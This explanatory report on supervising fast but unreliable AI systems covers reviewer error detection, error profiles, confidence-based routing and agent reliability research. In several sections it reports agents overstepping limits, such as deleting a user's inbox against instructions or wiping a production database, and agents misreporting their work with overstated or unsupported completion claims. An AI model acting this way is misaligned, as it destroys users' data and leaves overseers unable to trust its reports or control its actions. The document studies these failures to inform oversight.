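# How far fast but unreliable AI systems can be supervised, and what supervision costs

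## What it means to supervise an AI system

Supervising an AI system means checking what it produces or does, with the power to correct or stop it. Many writers call this oversight. The reviewer is the person who does the checking, such as a claims handler who reads AI-drafted decisions before they go out, or a programmer who watches an agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions, such as running commands or using a browser.

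The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under its Article 14, as Langer, Lazar and Baum summarise it, the people in charge should be able to interpret the system's outputs correctly and to override them or halt the system, for example with a stop button. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls these two abilities monitoring and intervention, and gives each its own preconditions. Monitoring requires that signs of an error reach the reviewer, who has to notice them and read them correctly. To intervene, the reviewer needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that still works at that point.

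### Noticing and correcting can fail separately

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied a case in which people could easily correct an AI but had trouble noticing that it was failing. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The participants gave the final answer each time, so they could always overrule the AI. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the experimenters cut the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where the AI was always wrong and every wrong answer participants gave matched the AI's. Half of them had classified each sound unaided before seeing the AI's answer, and those unaided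 answers did not get significantly worse. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% did. The study is small and its setting artificial, but a faulty AI in a hospital might well be harder to notice because it could decline more subtly than this one.

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent with access to her email to confirm with her before acting. In February 2026 it began deleting her inbox anyway. She saw it happening but could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted the agent and killed its processes there, as IBTimes UK reported in *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue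 OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

An employer can take away a supervisor's power to correct an AI system, just as a software fault can. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work.

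Sterz and colleagues add two conditions about the reviewer. One is self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show. The other is an intention that fits the role. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices, could in theory override the automated notices. But their performance targets favoured issuing more notices, and according to the EDPS, many employees processed them without proper review.

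### A worked example

Suppose an insurer's AI drafts 1,000 decisions a day and reviewers read every one before it goes out. The figures that follow are illustrative.

The error rate, p, is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. Here it is 4%, so 40 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewers catch. Here it is 60%, so they catch 24. The other 16 are escaped errors, which pass review and reach customers. Escaped errors make up p × (1 − d) of all outputs, or 0.04 × 0.40 = 1.6%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewers wrongly flag. Here it is 5%, so they flag 48 of the 960 correct drafts.

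| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Correct drafts | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 72 | 928 | 1,000 |

Two thirds of the flags are mistaken, even though the reviewers flag only one correct draft in twenty. This happens when errors are rare, because correct drafts then far outnumber faulty ones.

The harm from the 48 false alarms depends on how flagged drafts are handled. If a second person checks each one, the false alarms take up time. If the reviewer rewrites whatever looks wrong, some correct decisions become wrong. In the worst case all 48 do, and the insurer sends out 64 wrong decisions instead of the 40 the AI alone would have sent. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites research in which people did introduce errors into AI outputs that had been accurate or fair.

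Overall accuracy is a poor measure of supervision. The reviewers judge 936 of the 1,000 drafts correctly, catching 24 bad ones and passing 912 good ones. Someone who approved all 1,000 without reading them would catch no bad drafts but still judge 960 correctly.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed in the 1950s to analyse judgements on noisy evidence, deals with this problem by measuring sensitivity and response bias. The theory assumes that each draft arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, who objects whenever it passes a threshold. Wrong drafts arouse more suspicion on average, but the groups overlap, since some wrong drafts read smoothly and some correct ones look odd. Sensitivity is how far apart the wrong and correct drafts lie on this scale of suspicion. Response bias is how readily the reviewer objects,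 which depends on the threshold.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to people who supervise AI. They argue that supervision depends on reliable error detection, and that features of the task, the system and the person can each affect sensitivity or response bias. They count unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones, so somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can sort the reviewer's objections into hits and false alarms.

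The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime", a different quantity from the detection rate d):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the insurer's reviewers, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.90. A reviewer who was guessing would have a d′ of zero. The threshold, c, is minus half the sum of these two z values, which gives 0.70. A positive c means the reviewer wants a good deal of evidence before objecting.

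If we hold sensitivity (d′) fixed, we can calculate what happens when the same reviewers become more or less willing to object. The last row of the table shows what happens when their sensitivity is higher instead.

| Reviewers | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors escaped | Correct drafts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reluctant to object, d′ = 1.90 | 40% | 1.6% | 24 | 15 |
| As in the example, d′ = 1.90 | 60% | 5% | 16 | 48 |
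| Readier to object, d′ = 1.90 | 80% | 14.5% | 8 | 140 |
| Much readier to object, d′ = 1.90 | 90% | 26.9% | 4 | 258 |
| Better at telling right from wrong, d′ = 2.49 | 80% | 5% | 8 | 48 |

A manager who tells the reviewers to be stricter can halve the escaped errors, from 16 to 8, but this causes 92 more false alarms a day. To halve the errors without adding false alarms, the reviewers have to get better at telling right drafts from wrong ones, which might take more time, better information or more skill. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on the design of tests for people who work with AI, points out that a test that scores only hits rewards reviewers for being suspicious. A test of reviewers therefore needs correct items among the wrong ones, including correct items that look surprising. It also needs a fair number of errors. A reviewer who catches all five errors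 in a short test has a detection rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit to the count and one to the number of errors, giving 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

Response bias can change while sensitivity stays the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw the AI's recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than those who worked alone, but neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the change. Knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but had no effect on the threshold for accepting a theme. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, and they were looking for themes, not the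 AI's mistakes, so we can infer little about claims review from the size of the shift.

The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and correct work, which may not hold for real reviewers. A common alternative is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item arouses more suspicion than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reported an AUC of 0.77 when 12 experts rated their agreement with an AI's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had falsified some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Even with errors that large, the experts' ratings put a wrong score and a sound one in the wrong order nearly a quarter of the time.

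### The work that automation leaves to people

Engineers met these difficulties long before modern AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied industrial plants and flight decks, where automatic controls did the routine work and a human operator stood by for trouble. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers who distrust the operator automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rare, hard tasks they could not automate. When the operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong. This calls for more skill than usual, but the operator has spent months watching a machine, with little chance to practise.

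Watching is itself hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write a log did not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The insurer's reviewers are better placed to stay attentive, because they are actively reading and one draft in 25 is wrong. If the AI improved until one in 250 was wrong, their work would be more like the operator's. If they still caught 60% of the errors, the number they missed would fall from 16 a day to fewer than two, but Bainbridge's argument gives reason to doubt that they would still catch that many.

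Bainbridge saw a deeper problem in asking a person to check a machine that does the job better. The computer decides faster and considers more factors, so the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear what standard the operator should use. She called this "an impossible task". That conclusion is too strong for work that someone can check later, against records and without time pressure, as an insurer can check a claim. It fits far better where the machine acts at once.

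### What speed changes

An AI system's output grows with computing power, while review grows only with the hours people put in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. The model is theoretical, but the paper notes that it fits how AI products have spread, since the first to spread widely were those whose output people can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code.

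Suppose the insurer's AI now drafts 10,000 decisions a day, and the reviewers still read 1,000 and catch 24 errors. The 9,000 unread drafts contain another 360 errors, so 376 escape, including the 16 that reviewers missed. The detection rate across the whole output has dropped from 60% to 6%, though the reviewers are as accurate as before. To keep it at 60% with reviewers of the same ability, the insurer needs ten times the reading hours, or some way to tell which drafts most need review.

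Speed also leaves less time for correction. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. It did so with a single request to the company's cloud provider, and a 30-hour outage followed, according to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A person watching the screen could have noticed at once and still been too late to stop it. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not exist.

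### The main arrangements

Organisations arrange supervision in a handful of ways, often several at once:

- Checking everything: a reviewer reads each output before it takes effect, as in the insurance example.
- Checking a sample: a reviewer reads some outputs, usually chosen at random, and the rest go through unread.
- Routing: the system sends a reviewer only some outputs, usually those it is least sure of.
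- Approving actions: an agent stops and shows an approval prompt, a request that a person allow one action before it goes ahead.
- Standing by to intervene: the system acts by itself while a person watches, ready to stop it or take over.

Different people may supervise the same system over different periods. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI's report on one patient, while a designer tracks the system's performance over many cases and retrains it if it drifts. The insurer could divide supervision the same way, since a reviewer who sees only one draft is unlikely to notice that the AI misreads a particular clause every time. The insurer can also hold a draft back until someone has read it. But an agent may have already deleted a file by the time a person looks, so supervision of agents relies largely on approving actions beforehand and being able to stop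 or undo them.

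## Finding out which errors the system makes

The insurer's reviewers catch 60% of wrong drafts, but that figure is an average over different kinds of error. They might catch nearly every wrong date and almost none of the invented policy clauses. To decide what people should check, a supervisor needs an error profile, which lists the mistakes the system makes and how often it makes each one. For each kind of mistake, the profile also records:

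- Whether it is visible on the page. Anyone reading a draft can spot a total that doesn't add up. To discover that a quoted clause doesn't exist, the reviewer has to open the policy.
- Whether it repeats across runs. If the system makes a mistake only some of the time, running it twice and comparing the answers may expose it. If it makes the same mistake every time, the answers will agree.
- Whether anyone can predict it. Errors that cluster in one type of claim, or that come with low stated confidence, tell the insurer where to send its reviewers.
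- Whether someone can undo it, and at what cost.

Suppose specialists check 500 of the insurer's drafts against the full claim files and find 20 wrong ones, in line with the 4% error rate. They then run the system five more times on each of those 20 files. The results, which are illustrative, might look like this:

| Error | Wrong drafts | Visible in the draft? | Reruns with the same error | Where it occurs | Can the insurer undo it? |
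|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a relevant document | 7 | No | 4 in 5 | Long files | Yes, on appeal |
| Misreads a photo or scan | 6 | No | 3 in 5 | Handwriting, damage photos | Yes, on appeal |
| Quotes a clause that doesn't exist | 4 | No | 1 in 5 | No pattern | Yes, on appeal |
| Adds up wrongly | 2 | Yes | 1 in 5 | No pattern | Yes |
| Emails the customer unasked | 1 | No, only in the activity log | 0 in 5 | No pattern | No |

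Someone who reads only the drafts can see 2 of these 20 errors, so telling reviewers to read more carefully would achieve little. Putting the claim file beside the draft might help a lot. Comparing two runs would expose most of the invented clauses but few of the omissions. A sample of 500 drafts is too small to catch rare errors reliably, because a mistake that affects one draft in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in it.

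### Invented facts and omissions

Invented citations are easier to count than most invented facts, because a checker can search for each one. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in about one biomedical paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that the share of papers with invented references at three leading language technology conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

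These rates cover only citations that had already got past authors, referees and editors, so they are a poor measure of how often a model invents a reference. One test of 13 models on writing citations found rates between 14% and 95%, according to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026). That paper also distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, year or other details. A quick search exposes a nonexistent paper more easily than a wrong year, but searches are becoming less dependable. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found a steep rise since 2024 in references that match no real publication but appear in Google Scholar, so a reviewer who finds the title listed there may wrongly conclude that the paper exists.

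How often a system invents information depends heavily on the model and the task. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on stroke-care questions in Japanese. It found invented information in nine answers from OpenAI's o3 in October 2025, and in none from five of the models it tested in June 2026. One of those five, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still made a critical mistake.

Reading Indian outpatient prescriptions from images was much harder. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 produced an average of 3.69 fabrications per run, the most of the four models tested. It filled in about 21% of the fields that the prescription left blank and skipped about 10.5% of the clearly legible fields. An omission on a form leaves a gap, but nothing marks a fact missing from a prose summary, so the reviewer has to know what the source contains.

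### False reports of completed work

Someone who delegates a task to an agent often reads only its closing report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compared 435 such reports from real programming sessions with the logs of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 37.24% contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. A separate set of 339 claims came from cases where an agent admitted a problem after a user challenged it. Of these claims, 69.3% overstated the success of the work.

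Many of these false reports accompanied real work. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository. Checking the test results would not have revealed the mistake. Dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time (median 5.6 minutes). These figures exclude the time users spent reading, testing and typing.

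The 37% figure depends on a broad definition that includes wrong counts and unsupported explanations. Outright pretence seems to be rarer. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups small tasks with a tempting shortcut that only looked like a solution. In 12 runs, most set-ups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice.

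An agent can also report success mistakenly because its own tests passed. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built software in stages. Among the stages that passed the agent's tests, 28.7% failed the hidden tests when the previous stage was sound, and 75.5% failed them when the previous stage had failed.

### Actions nobody asked for, and whether anyone can undo them

Agents sometimes do more than the user requested, such as deleting unrelated files. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested this on harmless tasks. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, but it did in 17.1% of cases when that statement was removed from the same scenarios. A test that states the limits more clearly than real users do will therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

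*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) took real coding sessions and had another AI continue them in the user's place. That AI steered three recent models towards situations that invited overreach. About seven in ten of the continuations received the lowest possible score for overeagerness. The situation affected the score more than the model did, so a supervisor would learn more by testing one agent in many situations than by comparing several agents in one.

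*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether people can undo agents' mistakes. The paper covers 16,118 episodes, drawn from 20,574 real coding sessions, in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Agents misreported their own work in 22.6% of the episodes and went beyond the request in 10.2%. In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was wasted effort or lost trust. The damage was easy to reverse in another 8.4% and hard to reverse in 0.07%, or 11 episodes. Five of those 11 affected systems outside the project.

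These figures are reassuring only for closely watched work. The sample contains the mistakes that developers noticed and complained about, often before the damage could spread. Of the problems that the log showed had been resolved, the agent had corrected just 3% unprompted. Severity was also hard to judge, and the AI that labelled the episodes agreed with human experts on it only 64% of the time.

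### Solving an easy task every time

Models that prove research-level theorems still fail at some things most people find easy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples counting objects in a picture, understanding physical space and recovering from a simple mistake during a long task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models get such things right. For one prompt, models must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

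The exam has 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants that need the same skill but change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools.

They scored the results with two measures, pass@k and pass^k. Suppose a model gets a prompt right on c of n tries. Then

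pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k tries is right, and pass^k the chance that all of them are. If a model is right on five of six tries, pass@1 is 83%. pass@4 is 100%, because any four of those tries include a correct one. pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%.

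For a family, the calculation combines the four prompts:

family pass@k = 1 − the product of (1 − pass@k) over the four prompts

family pass^k = the product of pass^k over the four prompts

With k = 4, this covers 16 tries. A model that answers three prompts perfectly and the fourth correctly on five of six tries has a family pass^4 of 33%. The table shows results for the top five models and four others.

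| Model | Right on one try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 99.8% | 41.6% |
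| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five scored 96–98% on one try and averaged 85.8% when all 16 tries had to be right. Small differences on one try become large ones on all 16. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on all 16.

The top five models' failures were concentrated on particular prompts, so they got all 16 right much more often than the roughly 60% of the time (0.969 to the power of 16) expected if failures were spread evenly and independently over all tries. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries. Rerunning the model would not expose those errors, and trying a different model might not either, since 15 of the 18 failed on one variant.

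A supervisor would struggle to predict these failures. Among the top 12 models, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing very similar prompts, so testing one example tells a supervisor little about the next. Supervisors also can't rely on what people find difficult, because human testers did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on images, while the models did the reverse.

An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception, chiefly misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A second AI judge's total was almost the same. In about 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, an error that would not look odd to someone without the picture. The wording of the answers seldom gave a warning. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of their failed cases, Google's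 in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. Giving the model more time to reason helped far more with text than with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from low to high increased its all-16 score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

None of these figures is an error rate for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test panel had failed it. However, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so the prompts were not chosen for those models' failures.

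People also make mistakes on these prompts. Four people tried each seed prompt once, without tools such as a calculator, and were right 90.8% of the time on the seeds in the final exam. That is lower than the top models' score on one try, even though the researchers had kept only seeds that at least three of the four people solved. The researchers didn't test people on the variants or give them repeated tries. If a person had a 90.8% chance of being right each time, and their mistakes were independent, they would get all 16 right only 21% of the time. The exam therefore shows that models are inconsistent, but it gives no reason to think that an unaided person would be more consistent.

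### Four dimensions of agent reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries define reliability, and derived twelve measures for AI agents. They group them into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
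- Robustness is whether it keeps working when tools fail, data formats change or a user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and how much harm follows.

The researchers wanted to separate reliability from accuracy. Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails on all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Giving consistent failure a high score makes sense for a supervisor, who can plan around an agent that always fails at a known task, but it means that a high score alone doesn't show that the agent performs well.

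One study tested 15 models, released over about two years, on general research tasks and simulated customer service. Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy did, with moderate gains in customer service and barely visible ones on the research tasks. Agents coped well with failing tools, but some still did worse when the instructions were reworded. In customer service, the most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund. The overall reliability score leaves out safety because averaging it in would hide rare but severe harm.

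Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they succeeded. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks could be well calibrated by stating 80% confidence on every task, which would not help a reviewer find the failures. On the research tasks, newer models were not noticeably better at giving higher confidence to successes than to failures, and some of the most recent models were worse.

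The customer-service test had only 26 tasks, and the newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Humanity's First Exam provides some evidence on later models. The share of families with all 16 tries right rose from 83.4% to 92.4% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% to 73.7% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Users benefit from these gains, but the gains don't show that reliability is catching up with accuracy in Rabanser and colleagues' sense, because the all-16 score rises automatically when a model gets more answers right.

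### How errors add up over many steps

If each of a task's n steps succeeds independently with probability s, and nobody repairs mistakes, the chance that all n succeed is sⁿ.

| Success per step | 20 steps all right | 100 steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99^100). But real tasks depart from this formula in several ways.

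The formula is too pessimistic because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the agent never fails on half of its 100-step tasks and succeeds on 98% of steps in the other half. It still averages 99% per step, but it completes 57% of the tasks without a mistake, rather than the 37% the formula predicts.

Mistakes also lead to further mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the previous one. The agents completed 95% of requests when they took them one at a time. From that rate, the formula predicts that 36% of chains will have no mistakes, and 39% had none. The formula works here because the chance of a flawless run depends only on how often each step succeeds when every earlier step was right. It doesn't cover what happens after the first mistake. In the chains, the agents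 failed about twice as often on requests that started from broken code as on those that started from sound code. This was partly because those requests were harder, but the agents did 9 to 19 points better on the same requests when they started from the developers' own correct code.

Repairing mistakes raises the chance of completing a long task. If the agent or a reviewer immediately fixes a share r of the mistakes, the success rate per step rises from s to 1 − (1 − s)(1 − r). At 99% per step, fixing half of the mistakes raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 61%. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, 39% of chains were flawless throughout, but 51% ended with code that passed every test, because agents sometimes repaired earlier damage. When the researchers told an agent after each failed request that its work was wrong and gave it one chance to fix it, completion rose to 59%.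 Repaired mistakes no longer harmed later requests.

Without such a message, agents seldom notice their errors. FeatureArc's agents left earlier errors unnoticed in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the earliest mistake that led to each failure. That mistake came at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the mistake before the task failed, such as a web page that didn't support the agent's belief. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs. When agents responded to a sign of trouble, they usually changed their next action but kept the false belief, and no response fully removed the error.

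The sample contains only failures, so we can't learn from it how often agents correct an early mistake and go on to succeed. Another limitation is that an AI did the annotation. In the runs where a comparison was possible, the AI placed the origin of the failure within one step of the decisive mistake marked by human labellers 59% of the time. It placed the origin before that mistake more often than after it.

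Restarting from a saved point would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have carried it into the next attempt. A reviewer who waits for the finished result will often be checking work done long after the mistake was made. Checking the plan and the first few results against their sources, before the agent builds on them, gives the reviewer a better chance of finding the mistake while it is still easy to correct.

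## Choosing which outputs a person checks

The insurer's AI drafts 1,000 decisions a day, of which 40 are wrong, and the insurer's reviewers catch 60% of the wrong drafts they read. If they have time to read only 300 drafts a day, someone has to choose which ones. The table compares the main ways of choosing which finished outputs a person checks, using illustrative figures that the rest of the section explains.

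| Arrangement | What people do | Errors caught, of 40 | What escapes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | Read 1,000 drafts | 24 | Errors the reviewers overlook | Reading time that grows with output |
| Check a random sample | Read 300 drafts | 7 | Most errors, because 700 drafts go out unread | A truly random choice |
| Route by confidence | Read the 300 least confident drafts | 19 | Errors the AI makes confidently | A score that tends to be lower for wrong drafts |
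| Judge independently | Decide 1,000 claims without seeing the drafts, then settle disagreements | Up to 36 | Mistakes that person and AI share | Two separate judgements and a way to settle disagreements |

### Checking everything or a random sample

Checking every output doesn't require knowing where the errors are. Apart from the labour, the drawback is that reading every correct draft produces 48 false alarms a day.

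Checking a random sample of drafts catches few of the errors, but it shows how common errors are across the whole output, including in drafts nobody would have thought to question. If reviewers read 30% of the drafts and notice 60% of the errors in them, they catch 18% of all errors, about seven a day. If a thorough check of 300 random drafts finds 12 errors, the error rate is probably between about 2% and 7%. This estimate is reliable only if the drafts are chosen at random, because reviewers who pick the shorter files will miss the omissions that occur in long ones.

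### The arithmetic of routing

Suppose the AI attaches a confidence score to each draft, and the 30% of drafts with the lowest scores contain 80% of the errors. Those 300 drafts contain 32 of the 40 errors. Reviewers who catch 60% of them find about 19, or 48% of all errors, with 30% of the labour of checking every draft. They miss 13 of the remaining 21, and the other 8 are in unread drafts. False alarms also fall, from 48 to about 13, because the reviewers see only 268 correct drafts.

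In general, reviewers who read only the routed drafts catch h × d of all errors, where h is the share of errors that fall in those drafts and d is the share of the errors there that reviewers detect. If a share p of all outputs contain errors, then p × (1 − h × d) of outputs still contain errors after review. That is 2.1% here, compared with 1.6% when reviewers read everything.

Everything depends on h, which in turn depends on how well the score separates wrong drafts from correct ones. The AUC measures this. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct draft has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width for correct and wrong drafts, we can calculate h from the AUC:

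| AUC of the confidence score | Errors in the least confident 30% | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 80% | 48% |
| 0.71 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.60 | 43% | 26% |
| 0.56 | 38% | 23% |
| 0.50 (no information) | 30% | 18% |

At the bottom of the table, routing does no better than checking a random sample. Routing would do worse than a random sample if the AI were more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

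An insurer can estimate h from the specialists' check of 500 drafts, which found 20 wrong ones. If 16 of those 20 were among the least confident 30% of drafts, the estimate is 80%. With so few errors, the true figure could be from about 56% to 94%, which means routing would catch between 34% and 57% of all errors.

Drafts can also be chosen for review by the type of file instead of the AI's own confidence. In the insurer's error profile, 13 of the 20 errors were documents left out of long files or misread photos and scans. If long files and files with photos or scans make up 30% of claims, sending all of them to reviewers gives an h of at least 65%. The calculation still uses a 60% detection rate, which may be too high if the drafts sent to reviewers are the hard ones, and is certainly too high if reviewers see only the draft and not the file.

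### How good confidence scores are in practice

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents' stated confidence works for routing. Sixteen agent systems answered 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a percentage confidence. On the half of the cases used to set the routing thresholds, the AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, well below the 0.84 the insurer's example needs. Accuracy and AUC were almost uncorrelated, so more accurate systems weren't better at ranking their own answers.

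Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of those cases. We calculate from the paper's figures that the less confident half of GPT-5.4's answers contained about 62% of its errors, and the less confident half of Sonnet 5's contained about 70%. A random half would contain 50% on average.

This difference in ranking explains why, in Wang and colleagues' study of failed agent runs, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5 to reach a target of 76% correct verdicts. The researchers chose each threshold on one half of the cases, aiming five points above the target, and tested it on the other half. They counted the target as met only if the lower end of the margin of error reached 76%.

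No clinician reviewed the cases, however. The researchers assumed that a reviewer would get 90% of them right, and calculated the result from

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × r

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and r is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer gets right. The assumption matters a great deal. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers got only 68% right, but GPT-5.4 would need 81%. The assumption also sets a ceiling, because no amount of review could push reliability above 90%. An organisation that wanted 95% would need better reviewers, or an AI whose accepted answers were more reliable than theirs.

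The gap of almost ten points in review is also noisy. Agents tend to state a few round numbers, so a threshold can only fall between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five different values, and the only threshold that met the development target sent every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax M3 and was equally accurate, but it sent 61.9% of cases to review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. A supervisor would want to see how the share of cases reviewed grows over a range of targets before buying a system for routing.

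### Sampling the confident outputs

If reviewers read only the drafts routed to them, they won't notice if the AI starts making more confident errors. They can detect such a change by also reading a small random sample of the other drafts. In the insurer's example, the 700 confident drafts contain 8 errors. Reading 50 of these drafts a day takes 5% of the labour of reading every draft. Over 20 working days, reviewers would read 1,000 confident drafts containing about 11 errors and catch about 7. If the error rate among confident drafts doubled, they would catch about 14, enough to prompt an investigation.

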